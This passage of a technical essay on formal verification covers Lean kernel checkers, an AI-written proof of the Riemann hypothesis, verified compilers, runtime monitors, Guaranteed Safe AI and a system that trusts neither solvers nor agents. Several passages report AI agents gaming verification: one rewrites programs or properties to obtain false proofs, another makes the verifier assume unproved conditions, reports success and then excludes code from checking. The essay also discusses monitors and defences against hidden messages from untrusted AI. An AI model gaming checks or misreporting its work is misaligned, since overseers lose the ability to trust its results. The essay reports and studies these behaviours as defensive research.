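A *model* here is an interpretation that assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type. Lean treats a statement as a type whose members are its proofs, and the model interprets a false statement as the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche cannot accept such a proof.

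The construction follows Mario Carneiro's model of Lean's logic. It covers flaws in the logic itself as well as programming mistakes such as the missing check in July. If the logic's rules contradicted each other, some environments would have no model, and con-leche could not accept them.

Compiling con-leche could still introduce an error. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, *con-ron*. He then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that con-ron *refines* con-leche's checking algorithm, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the algorithm allows it to. Con-ron uses a different compiler and different supporting libraries, so a compiler bug that affects con-leche is very unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way.

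Carneiro's project, *lean4lean*, is older and more ambitious. It includes a formal description of Lean's logic and aims to prove that a kernel implements it. When the July bug appeared, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura believes that completing that part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the work to take a few more months. In early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it. Even with con-leche available, lean4lean will remain useful because it closely follows the official C++ kernel, so a proof about it would be good evidence that the official kernel's method is right.

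### Running the kernels

Lean 4.35.0, released in October, introduced `lake check`, a command in Lean's build tool, Lake. The command exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs the checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel runs with memory protection, so that corrupted memory stops the program instead of silently changing its result.

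The verified kernels are not slow. In October, con-leche needed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and finished in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests 36 Lean checkers, gives newer figures from late November. It calculates processor time from the number of instructions, so that the hardware doesn't affect the comparison. Its tests include 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones:

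| Kernel | Proved correct? | Time for Mathlib | Memory | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (C++) | No | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | 97 | 150 |
| nanoda (Rust) | No | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB | 97 | 148 |
| lean4lean (Lean) | In progress | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB | 97 | 143 |
| con-leche (Lean) | Yes | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB | 94 | 144 |
| con-ron (Rust) | Yes, relative to con-leche | 9.6 min | 4.2 GB | 94 | 144 |

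None of these five accepted an invalid proof. In the tests missing from their totals, con-leche, con-ron and nanoda gave no verdict, mostly because they do not support every feature, while lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. Nine other checkers in the Arena accepted at least one invalid proof. Some of the 36 are clearly experiments, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, but the result shows that writing a new kernel independently is not enough to make it trustworthy.

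One of the tests that con-leche and con-ron decline is called "cedar", presumably named after the authorization language whose Lean proofs an earlier section described. If so, a company that bases its payroll policies on those proofs cannot yet have them checked by a verified kernel. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept that test.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mathlib already contained a carefully reviewed statement of the hypothesis, so the main question was whether the proof was valid.

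The mathematician Andrew Sutherland reported the same day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. The exported proof is a 61 GB text file. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. Lean's own kernels, which use only one thread, were still checking the export when Sutherland last updated the page that evening, but the official kernel had already accepted every file separately.

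The copies of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither event was evidence against the proof, but a user who sees only that a checker did not accept a file could easily conclude that the proof is flawed.

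Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits found. The axiom list shows that the proof does not rely on compiled code, so that bug cannot have caused Lean to accept a false result.

By the next day, con-ron, the official kernel and several checkers from other developers had also accepted the full export. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore expresses full confidence in the proof. It describes the guarantee from con-leche and con-ron as "relative to set theory".

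### Gödel's theorem and the outside assumption

Con-leche's theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, meaning that its axioms do not lead to a contradiction. More work on con-leche could not remove the need for such an assumption.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system with clear rules and enough power to express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G. The system can prove this implication itself, so if it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G and would therefore be inconsistent.

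Con-leche checks proofs in Lean's logic, and its correctness proof is written in the same logic. If that proof needed no outside assumption, Lean's logic would in effect prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless the logic is inconsistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement.

Carneiro's model uses ordinary set theory with additional axioms stating that certain very large sets exist. Nobody has found a contradiction in this theory despite decades of study. We still have to assume that it is consistent, but that is much easier to accept than assuming that thousands of lines of kernel code contain no mistakes.

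### Compilers, hardware and the circle

Con-leche's theorem is about a program written in Lean, but the computer runs machine code produced by Lean's compiler. The bug Trail of Bits found was a mismatch between the two. Running con-ron as well makes an undetected compiler error much less likely, although con-ron's own guarantee relies on the Rust compiler being correct and on Aeneas representing Rust code correctly. Lean's developers want to verify parts of their compiler. Candle, the CakeML project's verified version of HOL Light, is further along because the project's compiler is already verified.

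A proof about a program cannot rule out a faulty processor or a memory error while the program runs. The obvious defence is to run it again on different machines. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export, so a random hardware fault is not a plausible explanation for the result.

Con-leche is meant to protect users against bugs in the official kernel, but that same kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A kernel bug could, in principle, have let a false step through in that proof.

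Checks by other kernels weaken this objection. The Arena has a test called "con-leche", which appears to be an export of that project, and both nanoda and the official kernel accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, but that adds little, since an unsound con-leche might do the same. Breitner has also published the idea of the proof, so readers can check the argument without relying on any kernel. A user would now be misled only if the proof of con-leche contained an error that several separately written programs all missed, and con-leche then accepted a false theorem because of it.

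The size of exported proofs may soon be a more practical obstacle. Checking the Riemann export with con-leche takes about 50 GB of memory, and Sutherland recommends roughly 100 GB for the complete set of checks. The 50-million-line project from the previous section is about three times as long as the Riemann proof. One of the proposed billion-line libraries would produce an export of about 3.6 TB if it had the same ratio of bytes to lines as the Riemann proof. De Moura says Lean therefore needs a binary format for exported proofs.

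## From a proved statement to a running system

Even if the payroll specification is faithful, the solver's certificate is valid, and every kernel accepts the proof about the encoder, the company has only a theorem about the letters F, A and O. Access to the payroll records depends on a server with a configuration file and a staff directory, so a contractor may still be able to open them.

The server may enforce different permissions from the ones the pipeline analysed. For example, the administrator might apply "finance and audit" to the main server while a backup server still has last year's file, which gives operations access. Someone might also give operations access for a weekend to fix an outage and forget to remove it.

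The facts behind the permissions can change too. If a contractor joins the audit group to help with the yearly check, they can then read everyone's salary, even though all three clauses still hold.

### A formal model of an ordinary program

The program that enforces the permissions needs checking too. Few programmers use a language designed for verification, and most of the libraries they rely on have no formal definitions. A language model can translate the program into a verifier's language, but a proof then applies only to the translation.

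In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) tested this approach on Python programs by translating them into Dafny. A model first writes definitions of the library functions from their documentation and infers which inputs are allowed from the program's description. The model then translates the program and the property to be proved, and searches for a proof.

A model can easily get a proof by changing the program it is supposed to verify. Lahiri's pipeline therefore hides the property from the model until it has written the library definitions, input conditions and translated program, then freezes all three. Each line of the translation must either quote its Python source line or be labelled as an addition. If the translation has errors, the model receives only syntax and type messages, which don't help it make a faulty program look correct.

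In Lahiri's example, a program adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average, and the property is that the result equals the ordinary average plus 1. A faulty version adds 1 to the total instead, so for the list 0, 0 it returns ½ where the property requires 1. The pipeline reports a bug only if Dafny proves that the property fails on a particular input like this one, not merely because a search for a proof fails.

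The test used 103 correct programs and 103 faulty ones, most of them under ten lines long. GPT-5.6 did the translation and the proof search. A second version of the pipeline translated the programs into C for CBMC, a tool that searches for violations within a limited number of loop passes and can therefore only report bugs. Lahiri compared both with a model that simply gave its opinion, and with an agent that could use Dafny without any of the restrictions:

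| Method | Programs with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted pipeline with Dafny | 62% | 92% |
| Restricted pipeline with CBMC | 35% | 90% |
| Model's opinion, no proof | 100% | 72% |
| Agent with Dafny, no restrictions | 98% | 50% |

The unrestricted agent produced proofs that Dafny accepted for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. In 57% of the false proofs, the agent had rewritten the program. In 35%, it had restated the property using its own library functions, and in the rest it had assumed something it needed to prove.

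Most of the restricted pipeline's mistakes came from the input conditions. It produced counterexamples to six correct programs. In each case, Python does violate the property on that input, but the program was presumably never meant to accept it. For example, one program computes a remainder modulo p, but its description omits the requirement that p be positive. Two faulty programs passed because the translation accepted only lists of whole numbers, while the bugs appeared with decimals. Similarly, if the translation of a payroll program gives each person exactly one group, the proof will miss any bug that affects a contractor who is also in audit.

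Hiding the property did not prevent every kind of copying. One faulty program returns the largest number in a list plus 1. When the model had to define Python's `max` function, it copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, so the faulty program matched the definition.

Lahiri says the method is not end-to-end verification, because nobody has proved that the translations or the descriptions of Python and its libraries are right. The aim is high measured accuracy, perhaps 99.99% one day, with an inspectable proof for every verdict. At 92% accuracy, about one verdict in 13 is wrong. Newer models may do better, but the restrictions do not make up for a weak model. With GPT-5-mini, the pipeline produced correctness proofs for 38 of the 103 faulty programs.

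### Verified fixes for real software

New code in large programs calls a lot of old code, a problem that short exercises avoid. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds specifications and proofs to 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. Each report comes with a known Python fix and hidden tests.

For every bug, the system writes a specification and a version of the fix in a language that a verifier can handle. It uses three verifiers: Nagini (for Python with type annotations), the Lean-based Velvet, and Lean itself. Verification must succeed on the fixed code and fail on the original buggy code. The system does not verify the old functions that the fix calls, but assumes an axiom describing each one.

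One of the bugs was in a plotting library, which cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's limits from a simplified list of points. The specification requires the limits to fit tightly around all the points. The fix calls an existing function in a mode that should keep every point, and the axiom states that it does.

The guarantee has the following form. Let I be the verified version of the fix, S the specification, A the axioms and P the Python patch:

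*If I meets S assuming A, and P is equivalent to I, then P resolves the issue and passes the hidden tests.*

The equivalence of P and I is an assumption. The verified code and the code that runs are different texts, usually in different languages, and Ma and colleagues accept that they have no formal proof connecting the two. To look for differences, they run the verified version and the real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs and use language models to search for a step where the two diverge. A model must first translate Velvet and Lean code back into Python, and Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee. They test the axioms similarly, by running the old functions on random and hand-picked inputs.

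Such tests can miss behaviour that depends on time or history. Suppose a new payroll check calls an old function that looks up a person's groups, and the axiom states that it returns the groups in the staff directory. If the function caches its results for a day, someone who left finance this morning can still open the records, and a test that starts with an empty cache won't detect this.

Ma and colleagues then used the benchmark to test Claude Opus 4.8. Without a verifier or specification, its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the bugs. When another model searched for inputs on which these patches behaved differently from the known fix, the figure fell to 58.2%. Almost a third of the patches that had passed therefore behaved differently from the known fix on some input, although some of the differences may concern behaviour that the bug report did not specify.

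Giving the agent a verifier and asking it to write its own specification did not help. The test pass rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier. Giving it a correct specification raised the pass rate to between 94.0% and 96.2%. An agent told only which functions to change reached 88.2%, so that information accounts for only part of the gain.

On average, 56% of the agent's own specifications passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the behaviour that the bug report called for, though it was usually right about the functions it did describe. For example, a payroll specification would have this fault if it covered the web page but not the nightly export of the same records.

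### From source code to machine code

Even when a proof applies directly to the source code, users usually still have to trust the compiler, as with con-leche. A compiler bug could turn a correct access check into a faulty program.

*CompCert*, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof in Rocq that rules this out. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy led its development. The proof concerns a program's *behaviours*, meaning what an outside observer can see, such as its input and output and whether it stops. Let Beh(s) be the possible behaviours of source program s, and m the machine code that CompCert produces from it. If s has no undefined behaviour, then

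Beh(m) ⊆ Beh(s)

So the machine code m never does anything that the source code s could not have done. If the programmer has proved that the specification allows every behaviour of s, then the specification also allows every behaviour of m. CompCert translates a program in many small passes, and its developers proved a containment like this for each pass and then combined the results.

The condition about undefined behaviour matters in C because the language standard places no limits on what happens after certain mistakes, such as reading a variable that was never set. Suppose an access check sets the variable `allowed` for finance, audit and operations, but not for a new group called "interns". When the check runs for an intern, the program reads `allowed` without having set it. CompCert's theorem does not cover such a program, so the proof about the source code has to show that this never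 happens.

Programs compiled with CompCert often run about as fast as those from an old version of the compiler GCC with light optimization. CompCert's guarantee does not fully cover CompCert itself, because users have to trust the other tools that turn the verified compiler into an executable. CakeML, the compiler used for the certificate checker cake_lpr, compiles a dialect of the language ML. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, so their theorem also covers the compiler's own machine code. The theorem still allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory.

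Python programs don't have this protection, because Python normally runs in an interpreter that nobody has verified. A verified compiler also cannot ensure that a company installs the compiled program everywhere, since a forgotten backup server can keep running last year's version.

### Checking each action of an AI agent

A program's source code fixes what it can do, so a single proof can cover every run. But an AI agent chooses each step as it runs, so nobody can prove in advance which steps it will take. George Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* therefore puts a check around every action.

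Each tool the agent can use has a *precondition* and a *postcondition*. The agent proposes an action, and a small program tests the precondition against the current state of the system. If the precondition holds, the program carries out the action and tests the postcondition against the old and new states. For a tool that gives a group access to payroll, the precondition might be that the group has no contractors, and the postcondition that nothing else in the list of permissions has changed. The starting state of each step must match the final state of the step before. A Lean proof shows that every action in an accepted sequence satisfied its conditions.

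The postcondition is checked after the action, so it can reveal damage but not prevent it. For an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing the salary list, the precondition has to provide all the protection.

Koomullil tested the preconditions in a sandboxed file system, where a GPT-5 agent's possible actions included listing, moving and deleting files. The rules concerned a file's location, owner and age, and how many files the agent had deleted. Koomullil had planned to trick the agent into unsafe actions with hidden instructions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly, as if the agent had proposed them. The test shows how well the check works, but not how often a real agent would need it.

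The check blocked 12 of the 18, or 67%, well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5, or 28%. Neither blocked any of six harmless actions that moved, deleted or otherwise changed files.

The six actions that got through broke no rule. Five were deletions by an agent with permission to delete five files, and the check blocked its sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file and, by design, the rules for moving files did not depend on a file's age. A perfect check of the same rules would also have scored 67%, so the target was unreachable with these rules. The result is good evidence that the program enforces the rules it is given, although 18 actions is a small sample and Koomullil picked them by hand. It also shows how easily rule writers can leave out a case, like the missing clause 3 in the payroll specification.

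A precondition also covers only the moment of the check. The audit group may have no contractors when the agent gives it access in January, but a contractor who joins the group in March will get that access too.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A *runtime monitor* checks, while a system runs, that the assumptions behind its proof still hold. For payroll, a monitor could compare the finance and audit groups with the company's list of contractors whenever someone opens a record. If it finds a contractor in either group, it refuses that person access and alerts the administrator. This would block the contractor who joined in March, as long as the list is up to date.

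Refusing access is a simple fallback. A vehicle can't simply refuse to be moving, so it needs another controller that can bring it to a safe stop. Suppose an AI system drives a vehicle towards a wall at speed v, and the monitor can step in every T seconds. The vehicle accelerates by at most a, and its brakes slow it by at least b. The monitor lets the AI system continue only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

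d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms add up to the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 metres per second, with T = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared, the total is 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres. The monitor therefore allows the AI system any action for another half second if 20 metres are left, but brakes at once if only 17 are left, and the vehicle then stops after 10 metres.

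This proof doesn't depend on how the AI system makes its decisions. The system could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the vehicle stays safe as long as the brakes can still stop it in time. *VeriPhy*, a set of tools from 2018, automates much of this design. It derives the monitors from a proved model of a vehicle and its controller, then uses CakeML to produce machine code that switches to the fallback when a monitor detects a violation.

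The result still depends on b. On ice the brakes might decelerate the vehicle at only 2 metres per second squared, and stopping from 10 metres per second would take 25 metres. A monitor can detect that the vehicle is slowing less than the model predicts, but only once the vehicle is braking. By then it may be too late, and the fallback relies on the same brakes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance to very capable AI systems. In their design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that an output meets the specification according to the world model. Only outputs that pass the verifier take effect.

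The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, a specification for an AI system that manages a power grid might limit how much a plan can raise the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, adds a defence against hidden messages. An untrusted AI system with many valid answers could use its choice of answer to send a signal or influence people. If the verifier also proves that only one valid answer exists, the system can only give that answer or decline. The payroll problem is an example because it has a single solution.

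The main objection is that nobody can prove a world model right, because a proof connects formal statements and the world is not a formal statement. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes the modelling of biology that some proposals require as "wildly past the state of the art".

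Ammann agrees that no model is perfect, but replies that a guarantee needs only a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and possibly more. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real figure is 20 or 45. Monitors can watch for departures from the model, and operators can limit each guarantee to a short period, after which the AI system shuts down unless the verifier approves it again. Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that people can examine them.

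In the vehicle example, engineers who are unsure about the road can set b to 2 instead of 5. The proof then covers ice, but the vehicle must start braking about 35 metres from the wall. If they want to cover every possible brake failure, b is zero, no distance is enough, and the vehicle is never allowed to move. Someone still has to decide how bad the brakes could be, based on tests and experience.

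Engineers can probably find a value for brakes that is both safe and useful, but it is much less clear that anyone could find one for people. A critic commenting on Ammann's post asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like, since the proposal is partly about AI systems that might manipulate their users. If a model allowed for every way a person might react to a message, probably no message could be proved safe.

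In another comment, a writer who is apparently Hatfield-Dodds argues that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if the guarantee were real. That seems too strong, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks the condition. But the word "guaranteed" does make the condition easy to forget. The commenter accepts that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, and asks for a working demonstration instead of more papers.

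Ammann claims that the approach deserves serious investment, but not that it is certain to work or that it would remove every risk from AI.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt at a demonstration is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a research agency funded by the British government. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. This was meant to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

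In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, and later moved that part's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, gives as a second reason that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to be reached in time to matter.

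The applications now focus on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include both systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

Software is a more promising place to start than a power grid or a human body, because engineers can inspect the code they are modelling and often prove facts about it directly. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. People had to write those proofs, and the work increased steeply with the size of the system. ARIA hopes AI will reduce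 that work. As this happens, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme is about helping people examine them.

The new focus leaves the critics' doubts about the physical world mostly unresolved. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications. The first-round projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. Ammann's plan still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

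## A verification system that trusts neither its solvers nor its AI agents

A company that verifies its payroll server with the Rust verifier Verus has to trust its own specification. The result also depends on Verus itself, the solvers it calls and the Rust compiler, as Lattuada, Hance and colleagues explain in *Verus* (2024). If AI agents wrote the program and its proofs, they may also have made mistakes or exploited weaknesses in the verifier.

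Philipp built a system in 2026 to try to shorten this list. The certificate checkers and many of the solver bugs described in earlier sections come from this work. AI agents wrote all of its code, definitions and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs. The system's name, "zero trust", comes from network security, where a device's location on the company network is no longer the main reason to trust it (Rose, *Zero Trust Architecture*).

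An earlier project shows why the system does not trust its agents either. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that agents wrote and a verifier checked, which required proving 49,280 separate conditions. When an agent could not prove some of the conditions, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places instead. Mistakes could also survive proofs that used neither workaround. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields when deriving the encryption keys. No specification covered their order, so every proof succeeded, and the fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with a standard SSH program.

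### Frozen specifications and the manifest

Every specification in the newer system begins in the proof assistant Isabelle. The specification for SAT certificates, for example, defines clauses, solutions and the steps a certificate may contain. The agents must then prove that if the checker accepts a certificate, the clauses have no solution.

A person checks that the specification has the intended meaning, while agents search for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. The system then *freezes* the specification by rejecting changes from the agents that write the program. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence.

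In the payroll pipeline, freezing would stop an agent from deleting clause 3 to make a proof easier. It would not help if clause 3 was already missing when the reviewer approved the file. Philipp accepts that freezing protects only against changes, and that a wrong specification can be frozen too. To catch misreadings of an existing language, the agents can compare a specification with a tool that already implements that language. They ran the Isabelle definition of answer-set programs on 958 small examples, and its solutions matched those of the solver clingo on all of them.

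The system does not accept an agent's evidence about its own work. A different agent rebuilds everything from a clean state, reruns the tests and often adds its own counterexample. The checking agent also makes mistakes. One of its comparisons passed only because the file names were wrong and there were no files to compare, though the agent noticed this itself.

Each program also comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything its guarantee assumes. It includes every fact accepted without proof, every trusted parser and the code that prints the verdict, with a reason for each. A separate program searches the code for unproved facts and reports an error if they differ from those in the manifest.

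### One query from Rust to certificate

Shah and colleagues give the example of a small Verus program that returns a number at least as large as every element of a list a. The program goes through the list and keeps an upper bound, ub, which it raises whenever it finds a larger element. The programmer supplies the loop invariant that, before the program examines element i, ub is at least as large as every earlier element.

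Verus has to show, among other things, that each pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Let ub′ be the bound after the pass. In simplified form, Verus sends the solver z3 four statements:

1. i is a valid position in the list.
2. a[j] ≤ ub for every j from 0 to i − 1.
3. ub′ is the larger of ub and a[i].
4. a[j] > ub′ for some j from 0 to i.

Statement 4 is the negation of what Verus must prove, so the invariant is preserved if the four statements have no solution. The real query has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds general facts about lists and other standard objects.

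Philipp's extended version of z3 returns a certificate. For this query, it could contain a step that names the position in statement 4 k, followed by a split into two cases. If k < i, then a[k] ≤ ub by statement 2, and ub ≤ ub′. Otherwise k = i, because no whole number lies between i and i + 1, and so a[k] = a[i] ≤ ub′. Both cases contradict a[k] > ub′. Unit propagation and the steps described earlier for new names, universal rules, congruence and whole numbers are enough for this argument.

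If z3 cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, which the checkers always reject. The checkers trace the final contradiction back through the steps it depends on, and only those steps have to pass, so a proof with holes elsewhere can still be accepted.

Two programs check the certificate. Agents defined the *reference checker* in Isabelle, proved it sound and exported it as a program. Other agents wrote the *fast checker* in Rust and verified it with Verus, using a specification that copies the Isabelle definitions line by line. The two programs have separate parsers, separate code for each rule and different compilers. Most queries count as certified only if both programs accept. The Rust version is there for speed. On the largest answer-set proof, the fast checker for such proofs was 30 to 45 times faster than its reference checker.

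The two checkers are not fully independent. The agents that wrote the fast checker had read the Isabelle definitions. Reviews and tests compare the Verus copy of those definitions with the originals, but nobody has proved that they match.

Neither checker supports queries about fixed-width integers, so the system handles them differently. A program verified in Isabelle translates such a query into clauses, an ordinary SAT solver refutes them, and a verified checker tests the resulting LRAT certificate. A single theorem covers these steps, but there is no second checker. The same program can handle floating-point numbers, but only with the usual rounding rule.

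### Comparing the query with the program

A certificate shows that a query has no solution, but the query may be wrong. Suppose Verus wrote "from 0 to i − 1" in statement 4. Statements 2 and 3 would then contradict it, z3 would correctly report that there is no solution, and both checkers would accept the certificate. But nobody would have shown that the new bound is at least as large as a[i].

Verus first translates the Rust code into a simpler language called AIR, which consists mainly of assumptions, assignments and assertions, and then translates the AIR program into the query for z3. Philipp's *validator* checks the second translation. It reads the AIR program from Verus's log, computes the verification condition itself and compares it with the query that z3 received, allowing only harmless differences such as renamed variables. An Isabelle theorem states that if the condition is valid,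 no execution of the AIR program can fail an assertion.

The validator then writes out the text it has approved, and the checkers certify exactly that text, so the system cannot validate one query and certify another. The validator would catch the wrong range in statement 4 if the mistake arose in the translation from AIR. But if Verus had already made the mistake while translating the Rust code, the AIR program would contain it too, and the validator would approve it.

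Philipp covers less of the translation than Parthasarathy and colleagues do for Boogie, but also checks the solver's answer.

### The checkers' own verification

Verus verified the fast checkers, but it trusts z3, so a bug in z3 could have let through a false proof about the program meant to catch z3's bugs. To close this gap, Philipp ran the system on its own three fast checkers, which handle SAT, SMT and answer-set certificates. Each query Verus produced while verifying them went through the steps described above.

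The fast SMT checker thus helps to certify its own verification, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the reference checker must also accept the same certificates, and its soundness proof depends on Isabelle's kernel instead of Verus. The separate route through Isabelle serves the same purpose for fixed-width integers.

When Verus's standard library was built, z3 checked its proofs. In a separate run, the system certified 95.9% of them. The remaining 87 still depend on z3 being correct, and most involve nonlinear arithmetic or a theory of shared resources that uses real numbers.

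### Certificates for answer-set programs

Certificates for answer-set programs need a type of step that ordinary SAT certificates lack. Suppose one rule lets Dana read payroll if she may approve it, and another lets her approve payroll if she may read it. In ordinary logic, both permissions could be true, since each rule would then hold. They can't both be true in an answer set, because they support only each other. Philipp's format has a step that takes a set of facts and adds a clause requiring support from outside the set. If there is no other rule about Dana, both permissions must be false.

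The format builds on *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (2019), which Philipp co-wrote. That paper introduced certificates showing that a program has no answer set, and proved that every such program has a certificate. The new format adds direct support for conditions such as "at least two of these four facts" and for proofs that a solution is optimal.

Agents modified clingo in seven stages so that it produces these certificates. At each stage, both checkers had to accept every proof from a large set of test problems, and clingo's answers and search statistics had to match those of the original version. Writing the proofs makes clingo take about 16% longer.

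The certificates apply only to a program after grounding, so they would not reveal that the grounding step had left out a contractor.

### Coverage and cost

Philipp tested the Verus part of the system on 20 Rust packages, or *crates*. All 3,726 queries passed both certification and validation. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the other 16 went through the route for fixed-width integers.

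All the crates were the project's own. The three fast checkers account for 3,533 of the queries, or 95%. The other 17 crates were small examples, nine from a tutorial Philipp had written earlier and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. The result therefore shows that the format covers the code it was built for, but not how much other Verus code it would cover. Queries that use strings or the SMT theory of arrays, for example, would not be certified. Estimating its coverage of other code would require a test like the one by Shah and colleagues, who evaluated their solver on 4,086 queries from four Verus projects they had not used to develop it.

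Checking took about as long in total as Verus's own verification, but the ratio varied considerably:

| Crates | Queries | Verus | Certification and validation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s | 7.3 |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s | 0.6 |
| SAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s | 1.8 |
| 17 examples | 193 | 21 s | 26 s | 1.2 |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s | 1.0 |

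The SMT checker crate accounts for most of the total time because Verus was unusually slow on it. Excluding that crate, checking took more than five times as long as verification. Like Philipp's other timings, these are approximate.

For answer-set programs, clingo ran 16,015 times on about 3,400 problems, with 100 combinations of settings. It wrote no proof in 322 runs because the proof format does not support the settings used. In the other 15,693 runs, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs, and 31 runs produced no valid proof. With clingo's default settings, 3,521 of 3,530 runs succeeded. These figures, too, probably overstate how well the system works, because the agents had used the same families of problems to decide whether each stage of their work was finished. In 44% of the 15,693 runs, the answer was a solution, which is easy to check without this system.

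### Faults that the agents' tests missed

The validator depends on the Isabelle definition of what AIR programs mean, so a mistake there could make it approve a wrong query. Before freezing the definition, Philipp had it reviewed six times by agents that had not written it. Four of the reviews found faults, while the validator's own tests all passed every time.

Some of the faults would have let the definition add false assumptions to a query. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a complete example in which the system reported a false result as both validated and certified. This happened because the validator and the SMT checker split the same text into symbols differently. They now follow the same rules and have since agreed on two million random or altered inputs. The example remains in the test suite as a case the system must reject.

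Another fault concerned the checkers' output. Agents made 500 small changes to verified code to test whether verification would detect them. Of the 492 changed versions that compiled, 396 failed verification, as they should. Most of the rest were harmless, for example because they made a checker reject more certificates than necessary. But a version of the SAT checker in which the two possible endings were mixed up also passed, and it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It passed because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the message shown to the user.

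The function that prints "verified" now requires a proof that the clauses have no solution. Agents then tried 23 faulty versions of this part of the three checkers, and all of them failed verification. The few lines that print the message are still trusted, because Verus cannot prove what appears on a screen.

The parser for fixed-width integers and floating-point numbers also had weak tests. A reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to it, and the original tests missed 15. Three of the missed changes could have produced false certificates, including one that made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which detect all 18 changes.

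### The seeded-defect test

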